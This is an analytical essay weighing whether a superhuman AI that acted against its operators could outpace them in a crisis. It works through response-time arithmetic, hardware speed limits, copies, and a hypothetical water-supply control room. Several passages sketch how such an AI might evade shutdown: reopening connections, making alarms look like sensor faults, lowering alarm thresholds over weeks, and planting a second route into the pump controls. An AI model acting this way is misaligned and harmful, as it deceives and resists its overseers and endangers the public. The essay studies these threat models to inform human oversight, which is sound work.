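# The speed and planning advantage of a superhuman AI in a crisis: the argument and its limits

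## What the claim says and how response time is counted

Some writers on AI risk expect that if an AI system more capable than its human operators started acting against their wishes in a fast-moving crisis, the operators would try to stop it and fail. They argue that the system would think so much faster than people that it would have worked out its next several moves before the operators had agreed on their first.

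In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He adds that the physical world, or the software such systems deal with, may hold them back. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that existing computer hardware could already support human-style thinking at 10,000 times human speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster.

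The claim is conditional. It concerns what would happen if a system turned on its operators, and leaves open whether any system would.

### The argument in four premises

1. The AI thinks much faster than people do.
2. More thinking per minute gives better plans.
3. Better plans decide how a crisis ends.
4. The operators cannot make up the difference in time.

Therefore, in a fast-moving crisis, the operators cannot stop the AI.

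The first premise needs a speed-up factor for a stated task. This factor is how many times faster than a person a system does a particular piece of thinking, so a factor of 100 means 100 minutes of human thought in one minute. It varies by task, and a pocket calculator has an enormous speed-up factor for long division but none for writing a letter. Amodei's essay gives 10 to 100 times human speed for absorbing information and generating actions, "hundreds of times faster" for how AI systems can operate, and ten to one for cognitive actions. The difference between ten and several hundred matters a good deal in an argument about minutes. The evidence on this premise comes from comparisons between computer hardware and the brain, and from tests of language models against a running clock.

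The second premise is that faster thinking produces better plans. A chess player with an hour to think will usually beat the same player with one minute, but a week of thought won't help anyone predict a coin toss. Most planning falls between these cases, and further thinking helps less and less. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon. Games, planning trials and research on the limits of prediction all provide evidence on how much extra thinking helps.

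To support the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that groups with fairly small advantages in science, technology and strategic planning have repeatedly come to dominate other groups, as the Spanish conquistadors did. But those conquests took months and years, so small advantages had much more time to compound than they would in a ten-minute emergency. More direct evidence comes from AI agents working in real computer networks and from rehearsed crises.

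The fourth premise has to cover everything the operators could do beforehand or with help. They can rehearse, run fast software of their own, and install automatic limits. These limits are safeguards, set in advance, that stop or slow a process without waiting for a human decision, as a household circuit breaker does. The main evidence comes from studies of people who work beside fast machines, along with crisis exercises and measured response times.

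### A crisis and its clock

The classic definition of a crisis, from the political scientist Charles Hermann's *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), is a situation that threatens high-priority goals, surprises the decision-makers, and limits the time to respond "before the decision is transformed". His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Once the Soviet missiles on the island were ready to fire, the United States could no longer have removed them without risking a launch, so American leaders would have faced a different and worse choice. The definition in *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) includes uncertainty as well as time pressure.

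In a crisis, harm grows or options close within a fixed stretch of wall-clock time, which is time as it passes in the outside world, the same for the AI and for the people. This time limit is the feature of a crisis that matters to an argument about speed, and it varies enormously from one crisis to the next. In 1950, President Truman took from Sunday evening to Friday morning to commit ground troops to Korea. Hermann counts that as a very short time, but notes that an incoming ballistic missile would allow even less. A three-minute telephone call takes up a negligible part of a five-day crisis but almost a third of a ten-minute one.

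A crisis also usually involves more than one decision. The encyclopedia entry *Crisis Management* (2014) explains that researchers often divide a crisis into "occasions for decision", the separate moments at which those in charge have to decide something. If one side completes a response in a quarter of the time the other side needs, it may make several decisions before the other has made one.

### The response-time sum

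Response time is the wall-clock time from an event to an effective reply, including the time to notice, decide and act. Nuclear engineers have long counted it similarly. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute published guidelines on how operators perform during a fire. The guidelines first count the delay until a cue, such as an alarm, reaches the operators, because without a cue they do not respond at all. They then add the time to detect the problem, diagnose it and choose an action, and the time to carry the action out, which includes walking to the equipment and putting on protective clothing. The time available ends when the action "is no longer beneficial". If the time required exceeds the time available, analysts must assume that the operators will fail, however skilled they are.

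With N for noticing, D for deciding and A for acting, a side that thinks at human speed has a response time of

T = N + D + A.

A side with speed-up factor *s* has

T = N + D/s + A.

The factor divides only the middle term. However large *s* becomes, T never falls below N + A.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their supplement. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding a horse to and from the store. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the store remains, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only two and a half times faster.

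The two authors think this limit is weaker than it looks, because a fast thinker can use its extra thinking to shorten the slow parts. They are discussing scientific experiments, but the point also applies to a crisis. A system with time to compare twenty possible actions may find one that takes effect in a second when the obvious one would take two minutes. N and A are fixed for a given action, but the system can change them by choosing a different action.

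### Ten minutes in a control room

Suppose an AI system runs the pumps and valves of a town's water supply. At minute zero it starts draining the main tank. By minute ten the tank is too low to maintain pressure in the pipes, and disconnecting the system no longer helps. The people on shift can disconnect it at any moment, but they would then have to run the pumps by hand all night, so they first want to be sure that something is wrong.

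| Part of the response | What the people do | Minutes (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Wait for the low-level alarm, which sounds only after the tank has dropped some way | 2 |
| Noticing | Rule out a faulty sensor | 1 |
| Deciding | Read through the system's recent commands | 2 |
| Deciding | Telephone the shift manager, confer and agree to disconnect | 3 |
| Acting | Cut the system's access and switch the pumps to manual | 1 |
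| Total | | 9 |

They succeed with a minute to spare, but would fail if the manager took two minutes longer to pick up the telephone. Real analyses have the same weakness. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2024) warns that a single figure for the time required can hide the variation between crews and conditions.

If everyone in the room and the manager could think and confer a hundred times faster, their five minutes of deciding would shrink to three seconds. The response would still take four minutes and three seconds, so it would be only a little over twice as fast as before.

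The same arithmetic applies to the AI. Suppose its sensors and logs update every ten seconds, working out a reply to the operators would take a human five minutes of thought, and the reply is to shut a large valve, which takes two minutes to close. With a speed-up factor of 100, its response time is 10 seconds plus 3 seconds plus 120 seconds, or 2 minutes 13 seconds. With a factor of 10,000, it is 2 minutes 10 seconds, only three seconds less. If the reply is instead to change a password, which takes one second, the totals are 14 seconds and 11 seconds. The kind of action therefore affects the response time far more than the further hundredfold increase in speed.

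While the people work through their nine minutes, a system with a factor of 100 can do fifteen hours of thinking, and one with a factor of 10,000 can do 1,500 hours, or more than 37 forty-hour weeks. The second premise depends on this extra thinking time. But the system still has only nine minutes of sensor data on the falling water to think about.

### Kinds of speed, and who waits for whom

A single speed-up factor combines quantities that can differ widely in the same machine. One is latency, the delay between giving a system an input and getting usable output. Language models produce text one token at a time, each roughly a short word or part of one. In *Ultra Instinct*, the roboticist Eric Jang (2025) put the wait for a model's first token at about half a second. He called this almost human speed but not quite, since people in conversation switch turns faster than that.

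However, the first token may be of no use, because many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore defines a separate measure for the time to the first token of the answer, including the time spent on reasoning. This second measure is the relevant one in the control room.

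Serial speed is how fast a system takes reasoning steps that each depend on the one before. Throughput is the total work it completes per second, including work done in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Ten people help more when the task can be divided, as when a family searches a house for lost keys. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* applies the distinction to AI hardware, where handling many requests in parallel is much easier than handling one request quickly. Checking a thousand valve records depends on throughput, while working out what the operators will do once a valve shuts, how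 to respond, and what they will do next depends on serial speed.

More serial steps help only up to the planning horizon, the point beyond which a plan's predictions are no better than simple guesses. A weather forecast for tomorrow is better than a guess, but a forecast for a particular Saturday next spring is no better than the seasonal average. In the example, anyone who knows the flow rates can predict the tank's level to the end of the ten minutes, but nobody can calculate whether the manager will be near the telephone.

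The last two terms distinguish systems that must wait for a person's response from those that can act in the meantime. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, as when a bank holds a payment until the customer confirms it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. If the water system needed approval for each command, the operators' nine minutes would only delay it, and would do no harm unless it could talk them into approving something or find a way around them. In the example the operators are on the loop, so the tank keeps draining while they confer.

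### Three versions of the claim

There are at least three ways in which the AI could win the ten minutes, and only one of them depends on quick reactions.

The AI might react faster than its operators. If they start to cut its access, it could open another connection within seconds, then a third when they close that one. None of these moves has to be clever. The essayist Gwern raises this possibility in *llms can be faster*, where he points out that AI systems could end up much faster than people without being much more intelligent. Whether this version of the claim holds depends on total response time, measured in wall-clock time and including both noticing and acting.

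Or the AI might plan better than the operators. It could choose its first wrong command so that the alarm looks like a sensor fault the operators have seen many times, and so that their usual remedy drains the tank sooner. This plan would work even if the AI took as long over each move as the operators do. Speed matters here only because it lets the AI think more in the available time. A fair test would compare the two sides' plans on the same information, with and without a time limit.

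The remaining possibility is that the AI prepared before anyone noticed. Over several weeks, it has slowly lowered the level at which the alarm sounds and set up a second route into the pump controls. At minute zero it has almost nothing left to decide, and the operators take six minutes to notice instead of the three they had counted on. A slow system could do this, so timing its reactions would not show how dangerous it is. The useful evidence would be a record of what it did in the weeks before the alarm.

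People also prepare in advance, and for the same reason. *Superintelligence 5* describes a shop assistant who sees someone stealing chewing gum. The assistant reacts no faster than anyone else would, but the company may have spent months or years on the procedures that put someone there ready to respond. Hermann expected governments to decide faster in threatening situations they had foreseen than in true crises, because they would already have a contingency plan. His example is the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. The American commander, General Clay, had sent Washington a proposal for an airlift by early April, and when the Soviets began to stop traffic on June 24, he called for one to begin the next day.

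## The argument from computing speed

Writers who expect an AI to think much faster than its operators usually argue from hardware. Electronic components switch far faster than brain cells fire, so a mind running on them should be faster by a similar margin. Published versions of the argument give speed-ups of 10,000 to 10 million times. They rest on much the same facts about neurons and transistors, but on different assumptions about how much work a computer must do to match one step in a brain.

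### Neurons, transistors and subjective years

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used a speedup factor of one million, which would fit about 19,000 years of thought into a week. In the chapter's scenario, an AI orders custom-made proteins by courier and uses them to build fast tools, so it spends most of the week waiting for the delivery. Yudkowsky writes that once the AI has these tools, people lose before they finish thinking that they should do something.

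Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) also gave artificial neurons a millionfold speed advantage over biological ones. His 2014 book of the same title gives a larger figure, ten million. In the passage, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, he compares neurons, which peak at about 200 Hz (200 times a second), with a modern microprocessor, which runs at about 2 GHz (two billion times a second). Signals also travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less, while computers can communicate at the speed of light. *Superintelligence 5* puts this advantage at a factor of about two million.

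Bostrom infers from these figures that the brain must do most of its work in parallel. Anything it does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. This inference matters more to the argument than the raw ratio, because a plan is a chain of steps, and the number of steps that fit into a second limits how fast anyone can plan.

Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the description from Bostrom's book. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also says that, at the lower speed, the emulation would see a friend's dropped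 teacup fall for several hours. This is a slight exaggeration, because a cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes to the emulation.

People who explain AI risk to newcomers have illustrated this speed advantage with slow-motion film. One film shows a crowd at a railway station, slowed until the people barely move. The viewer must then imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than humans, so that one year contains ten million years of their activity. Compared with such systems, people would seem about as active as plants. But the film slows the crowd by only 26 to 100 times, so it fairly illustrates a hundredfold advantage but is not evidence for a ten-million-fold one. The larger figure comes from dividing a processor's clock rate of about 1 GHz by a neuron's firing rate of 100 times a second. The argument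 applies this factor to acting as well as thinking, although a valve does not close faster when its controller thinks faster.

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It makes more allowance for the complexity of neurons. It takes a transistor that switches a billion times a second and a fast neuron that fires 100 times a second. It then supposes that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. The speed-up factor is

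1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

The thousand operations cover only the signal that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure for that computation, but would be surprised if it took well over a thousand further steps in series. They offer the result as an indication of what physics permits once somebody knows how to build such a mind, and do not claim that any present system runs at that speed. A reader can easily miss this because "existing hardware" sounds like the chips and models that companies run today, for which the figure of 10,000 is far too high.

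### From clock ticks to tokens

Ege Erdil's essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates a language model's speed by starting from the chip and working upwards.

1. The clock in a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, so one tick lasts a nanosecond. No useful work happens in a single tick. Fetching a number from the nearest store of memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
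2. Most of a model's work consists of matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of numbers. On Nvidia's A100 chip, any matrix multiplication at all takes at least 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.
3. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. This makes 200 in a row for every token.
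4. 200 × 100 microseconds is 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

A one-gigahertz processor runs through twenty million clock cycles in the twenty milliseconds it takes to produce one token. That number is larger than the ratio of a processor's speed to a neuron's, so the ratio is a poor guide to the speed of the whole system.

Erdil concludes that there is no meaningful sense in which current models think faster than people, but his numbers don't quite support that. At 50 tokens per second, a model performs 10,000 matrix multiplications in sequence every second, while Bostrom allows the brain about a hundred sequential steps. The two kinds of step are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests a factor nearer to a hundred than to one. A comment under the essay estimates more roughly that a person typing quickly writes about one word a second, and a model at 50 tokens per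 second writes perhaps 20. The same comment puts the computer's advantage in multiplying 32-bit numbers at a factor of ten billion or more. The supplement cites pocket calculators as a sign that computers generally become much faster than people soon after they can do a task at all, but by the comment's figures the advantage is several hundred million times smaller for writing than for arithmetic.

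### Why a thousand requests don't make one thought faster

A company that serves a model at 50 tokens per second to each request can produce many thousands of tokens per second in total, because the chip handles many requests at once. Every 20 milliseconds, it fetches the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and applies them to all the waiting requests together. Each request advances by only one token in that time.

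A model needs its earlier tokens to choose the next one, just as nobody can do the third line of a long division before the second. A thousand copies could explore a thousand plans at once and may well find a better one, but each copy would still take 20 milliseconds to produce each token.

A model can usually read a log much faster than it could write one of the same length, because the words already exist and the model can process them together.

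### Faster chips and smaller models

The figure of 50 tokens per second assumes the chip is used efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens per second, but this would waste most of the chip's capacity. It is also only an upper bound, because a single A100 could not fetch a large model's weights from memory nearly that fast. Some specialised chips are designed to reduce this memory delay. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with memory right beside the arithmetic units, and in 2025 it advertised more than 1,000 tokens per second for some large models.

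An engineer who works on AI chips, replying to Erdil, described an extreme design in which every connection in the model has its own multiplying circuit, so no multiplication has to wait for a free circuit. An H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, has about 560,000 such circuits. A model with 175 billion connections would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer estimated that this machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

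The engineer also pointed out that an AI that escaped from its owners would have to run on ordinary machines unless it found large pools of this hardware within reach. On ordinary machines, it would be much slower than any AI the authorities ran on the special hardware. Governments could also keep track of who had the chips. Others in the discussion doubted that the authorities would have an AI they could trust with the job.

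Another reply is that only part of a system needs to run quickly. A large, slow model can write a small program that reacts in microseconds. In the water-supply example, it could leave behind a script that opened a new connection whenever somebody closed the old one. The script would react faster than the operators could, but it would fail at the first move it had no instructions for. Smaller models fall between the script and the full model. They produce each token sooner than the full model because they have fewer layers, but they generally reason less well. The speed of a small model therefore doesn't support claims about how clever a large one is.

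Some people who accept the argument say that a factor of 100 would be enough. They are probably right about quick reactions, since raising the factor from 100 to 10,000 saved the AI at the pumps only three seconds. A larger factor could still help with planning.

### Light and heat

The time signals take to cross the engineer's machine limits its speed. A critic in the same discussion calculated that a brain-sized system with 10<sup>15</sup> multiplying circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole area could tick at most about 300,000 times a second. The engineer had put the brain's rate at roughly 1,000 a second. On those figures, the machine would be 300 times faster than a brain rather than a million times faster.

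The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. Some 10,000 chips, each with its own clock and joined by optical links, could all run at full speed. Large computers already work this way, but the delay remains because each layer of the model still needs results from the layer before, and the time per token includes every trip between them. The size of the delay depends on how close together the designers can put successive layers.

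The faster a mind runs, the longer such delays seem to it. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes a mind running a million times faster than ours, which lives a subjective year every thirty seconds and to which light seems slow. In one of that mind's seconds, light covers 300 metres, a little less than sound covers in one of ours. A signal to a computer 10,000 kilometres away takes at least 33 milliseconds, which the mind would experience as more than nine hours. A mind running 100 times faster than ours would experience it as about three seconds. A very fast mind therefore has to be compact, and a compact machine has less surface for shedding heat.

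Yudkowsky has used heat to argue for the large factors. The laws of physics require a computer at room temperature to give off at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat for each bit of information it erases. Neurons give off about a million times this minimum for each operation. If electronics could get close to the minimum, a machine could do a million times as many operations as a brain for the same heat.

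Sceptics reply that most of the energy in a brain or a chip goes into moving signals along wires, where ordinary materials set a much higher minimum energy use. Superconducting wires would avoid most of that loss, but the sceptics call them impractical. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* answers that superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so the objection is now about engineering rather than the laws of physics. This seems right, but a working machine is still a long way off. One sceptic compares a further millionfold gain in efficiency to the progress from Intel's 286 processor to a recent graphics card, which took the industry forty years.

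Power consumption gives a rough idea of how far present chips could speed up thought. Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second on 20 watts, and that an H100 chip does about the same on 700 watts. If one train of thought could spread perfectly over many chips, a mind at 100 times human speed would need 100 of them and 70 kilowatts. A speedup of 10,000 times would take 7 megawatts, and a speedup of a million times would take 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power-station unit. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and Erdil describes the difficulty of spreading one train of thought over many chips. Still, a hundredfold speedup looks possible with enough money, while a millionfold one would need different technology.

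### Ten minutes in tokens

According to Scientific American's *From Instantaneous To Eternal*, an average person speaks 150 words a minute and reads 250. At that rate, a person can say about 1,500 words in ten minutes. The table shows how much a model could write in the same time at three speeds. The slowest is Erdil's estimate, and the fastest is about what specialised hardware has reached. The conversion from tokens to words uses the common rule of thumb that one token is about three-quarters of an English word.

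| Tokens per second | Tokens in ten minutes | Words | Time for a person to say them | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30,000 | 22,500 | 2.5 hours | 15 |
| 200 | 120,000 | 90,000 | 10 hours | 60 |
| 1,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 | 50 hours | 300 |

These multiples are similar to the factors of 10 to several hundred that Amodei gives, and far below those in the hardware arguments.

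These speeds are already high enough to matter at the waterworks. In the earlier example, the AI had to work out a reply that would take a person five minutes of thought. Five minutes of thinking aloud is 750 words, or 1,000 tokens. With ten seconds for the sensors to update and one second to change a password, the AI responds in 31 seconds at the slowest speed, 16 at the middle one and 12 at the fastest.

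But a model may need many more words than a person would to reach the same conclusion. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts, the response times become 211, 61 and 21 seconds. The operators needed five minutes to decide, so the AI is still faster, but at 50 tokens per second its lead is small enough that somewhat longer reasoning or a faster shift manager would eliminate it.

### What a token leaves out

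Neuroscientists have tried to measure human speed in bits, which don't depend on words. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Comfortable speech comes to 13, and other skilled activities give similar figures. By the same measure, a model at 50 tokens per second produces roughly 200 bits per second, again about 15 times the rate of speech.

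The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both count text. Human senses take in information about a hundred million times faster than 10 bits per second, and researchers cannot yet explain why human output is so much slower. Much of what the brain does between input and output is never put into words. An operator who glances at a gauge and recognizes within half a second that the pump is failing has done something useful that a word count would miss.

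Counting tokens also gives them all equal weight, whether or not they advance the decision. A model does about the same amount of computation for "the" as for the word that decides which valve to shut, and much of its written reasoning repeats or checks what it has already worked out. Models that reason at length can even lose timed games by running out of time before they finish reasoning. The number of tokens per second measures how fast a model writes, but it is little help in predicting how many tokens a given decision will take.

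### A year's work in eleven days

A finished project avoids some of these problems because it allows a comparison between two ways of doing the same work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and he estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to convert it.

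In May 2026, Sumner rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He ran about 50 automated workflows, in which some copies of the model wrote code and others checked it for faults. The software developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

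Finishing in eleven days instead of a year is 33 times faster in wall-clock time. However, the year is Sumner's own estimate, and no team of engineers did the same work for comparison. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model.

More importantly for an argument about thinking speed, most of the gain seems to have come from running many copies of the model rather than from the speed of each one. Sumner had 64 copies working at once, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Each copy averaged about 20 lines a minute, or somewhat more if some were reviewing. At thirty-odd characters a line, this is roughly the pace of a very fast typist copying from a page. No typist could also translate the code at that pace, so each copy was certainly fast, but nowhere near 10,000 times as fast as an engineer.

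The writing also took up only a small part of the project. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how Zig patterns should map onto Rust ones, and tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the copies began undoing one another's work through the shared version-control system, and he had to change their instructions. The project's log shows nearly 800,000 lines added on the first day. None of the first draft worked, and the other ten days were spent mostly on getting it to compile, pass its tests, and cleaning it up.

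Those ten days were possible because Bun already had a test suite of about a million checks that didn't depend on the language of the underlying code. The model could make a change, find out whether it worked and try again, all inside the computer. The AI at the waterworks would have nothing like this. It could test its plan on a simulation of the pumps, if it had one, but it would learn how the operators respond only by making its move and waiting.

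## The argument from information, copies and choice of moment

An AI could also beat its operators without thinking faster than they do. It might know more than they do, run many copies of itself, or prepare in advance and choose when the crisis starts. Doubts about speed-up factors in the thousands don't weaken this argument, because each of these advantages would help even a system that thinks at human speed. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It that a strong advantage over people in only one or two respects may be decisive.

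### Reading every file

Suppose the waterworks has two million words of logs, messages and maintenance notes. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 133 hours to read them. A thousand copies of an AI, each reading at that speed, could divide the files and finish in eight minutes, although they would then have to pool their findings. An operator who only read during a ten-minute crisis would get through 2,500 words.

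This matters most when the useful facts are scattered. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost a few dollars at most and took minutes, where a human investigator might have needed hours. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report a similar gain on anonymous film ratings. With the least information, agents identified 79.2% of people, while an older matching method identified 56.0%.

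Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their own names are easier to identify than most. They also point out that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the models' advantage is lower cost. In a control room, an AI with access to the files could therefore learn things the operators could have found out about themselves but never had time to look for, such as which shifts respond slowly to alarms.

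### What copies add

Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each able to work on its own task. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that this "country" of copies would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, but he assumes the copies are fast as well as numerous. Holden Karnofsky estimates on his blog Cold Takes that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, assuming that training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

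Both estimates are for a developer's entire training cluster. The AI at the waterworks could use only the machines within its reach, which might run a few copies.

Copies can also learn from one another. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes thousands of identical digital agents that study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. This works because the copies have the same structure, so a change to one copy's weights has the same effect in another. Brains can't share knowledge this way, so a learner has to imitate a teacher, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

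However, most models in use today don't change their weights while they work, so in a ten-minute crisis the copies would have to send one another written messages, as colleagues do. AI agents did coordinate in a real incident in July 2026, but coordination is not automatic, and Sumner's copies began undoing one another's work within two minutes. Identical copies also share the same gaps, so if one misunderstands how a valve works, they will all misunderstand it in the same way.

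### *That Alien Message*

The best-known argument that a powerful mind could learn a great deal from very little data is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, and people read each change as a bit, a single binary digit. The flickering stops after about seven weeks. The message is 4,194,304 bits long, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photograph.

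Scientists find that the bits form a grid, and they eventually theorize that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and fits that theory, and physicists start working out how the objects move. The third grid leads them to revise the theory substantially. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as the theory predicts.

The senders then turn out to be slow and not very bright, and the humans' universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computer. The humans represent a fast AI, and the senders represent its operators. The humans study the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and end up with machines of their own in the senders' world. This takes half a billion years for the humans, which is only three days for the senders.

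Those figures imply a speed-up factor of about 60 billion, or 6,000 times Bostrom's ten million, so the story can't show what a mind at human speed would do with the same half megabyte. But Yudkowsky also makes a separate argument about the data, that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

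### How much the data contain

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. At best, *n* bits can pick out one possibility from 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely ones. Ten bits can pick out one from 1,024, and twenty can pick out one from about a million. By this measure, half a megabyte is an enormous amount. However, a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it, so the bits help only if they bear on the question.

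In the story they do. The senders provide clean pictures of a world with fixed laws, and each new grid tests the theories that people formed from the earlier ones. An admirer of the story later posted a coded file as a contest and allowed two weeks to decode it, and readers did it in two days. But the file held every number that the program behind it had processed, whereas scientists usually see a few measurements of a much larger system.

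The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued in 2023 that video of a falling apple is far less helpful. A webcam can show that apples accelerate downwards, but not that masses attract one another. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on each of them about ten billion times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shut out draughts. A twenty-first frame of video also adds little to the first twenty. titotal then reveals that the apple and grass in the article's own pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain no theory of gravity.

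Defenders of the story reply that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, while a photograph holds megabytes. An ideal reasoner could try every short program and keep those that match the pictures. But the reasoner must also guess that there is a camera, that it stands on a planet, and that the planet is far bigger than anything in view. A simpler, wrong theory may match the pictures just as well. titotal seems to be right about a few frames of an apple, but the objection has much less force against a system that has read most of what people have written about physics. titotal agrees that no real AI would have so little information.

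Large amounts of relevant data don't guarantee the right conclusion either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

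Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a similar model to do better by building in simple assumptions. They gave it positions as continuous numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and let it see only the most recent positions. The model fitted ellipses to the orbits when it had a long history, but worked out forces as Newton did when it had a short one. These were small models, so the results are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they show that what a system learns depends on its starting assumptions as well as its data.

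### Two sites and a coin toss

A law of physics is the same everywhere, so a good theorist has some chance of guessing it. In a crisis, an AI would more often need particular facts, such as where the operators are about to go.

Suppose the operators can take manual control of the pumps from a north station or a south station, and the AI has time to prepare for them at only one. The operators choose by tossing a fair coin out of range of any camera or microphone. The AI's guess has a 50% chance of being right, whether it thinks for a minute or for 1,500 hours. A thousand copies voting on the answer would do no better.

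Then a camera shows the crew arriving at the north station, and the chance rises to 100%. A slow system with the camera does better than the fastest possible system without it. Weaker evidence helps in proportion to its quality. If the AI has only a door sensor that is right nine times in ten, its guess is 90% likely to be right. If two such sensors agree, and their errors are independent, the chance is

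(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 98.8%.

Real operators rarely choose by tossing a coin. If they went north in 14 of their last 20 drills and still choose the same way, an AI that has read the drill reports can guess north and be right about 70% of the time. With more thought, the AI might do better by finding a pattern, for example that they go north when the road south floods. Thinking helps in that case because the past observations contain information that nobody has yet extracted. The operators can remove this advantage by tossing a coin.

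Choosing the station by coin toss keeps the AI from predicting their choice, but this would not help them if the AI could prepare for both stations.

### Which side knows more

The operators may well know things that the AI does not. They own its hardware and can record everything it does. They can also run a copy of it through simulated emergencies to see how it behaves, whereas the AI has no copies of the operators to test in this way.

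| Fact | Who is likely to know it | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| How each shift handled past alarms | The AI, if it can read the logs | The operators restrict its access, or search the logs with software of their own |
| What commands the AI has sent | The operators, if they keep a full record that it cannot alter | Nobody reads the record in time |
| The water level in the tank | Both, from the same sensor | An operator walks over and looks |
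| The emergency plan | The operators, if it exists only on paper | Someone emails it to a colleague |
| How the AI would behave in a new emergency | The operators, if they have tested it | The real emergency differs from the tests |

Operators can miss important information even when they have access to it. The senders in Yudkowsky's story apparently ran the humans' whole universe on their own computer, so in principle they could have found out anything about the humans, but they never suspected that there was anything to look for. Real operators would have a similar difficulty with a record that grew by 1,300 lines a minute, as Sumner's project did at its peak. AI's ability to read large amounts of text easily can help them too, because a separate AI could go through the record, provided that they had good reason to trust it.

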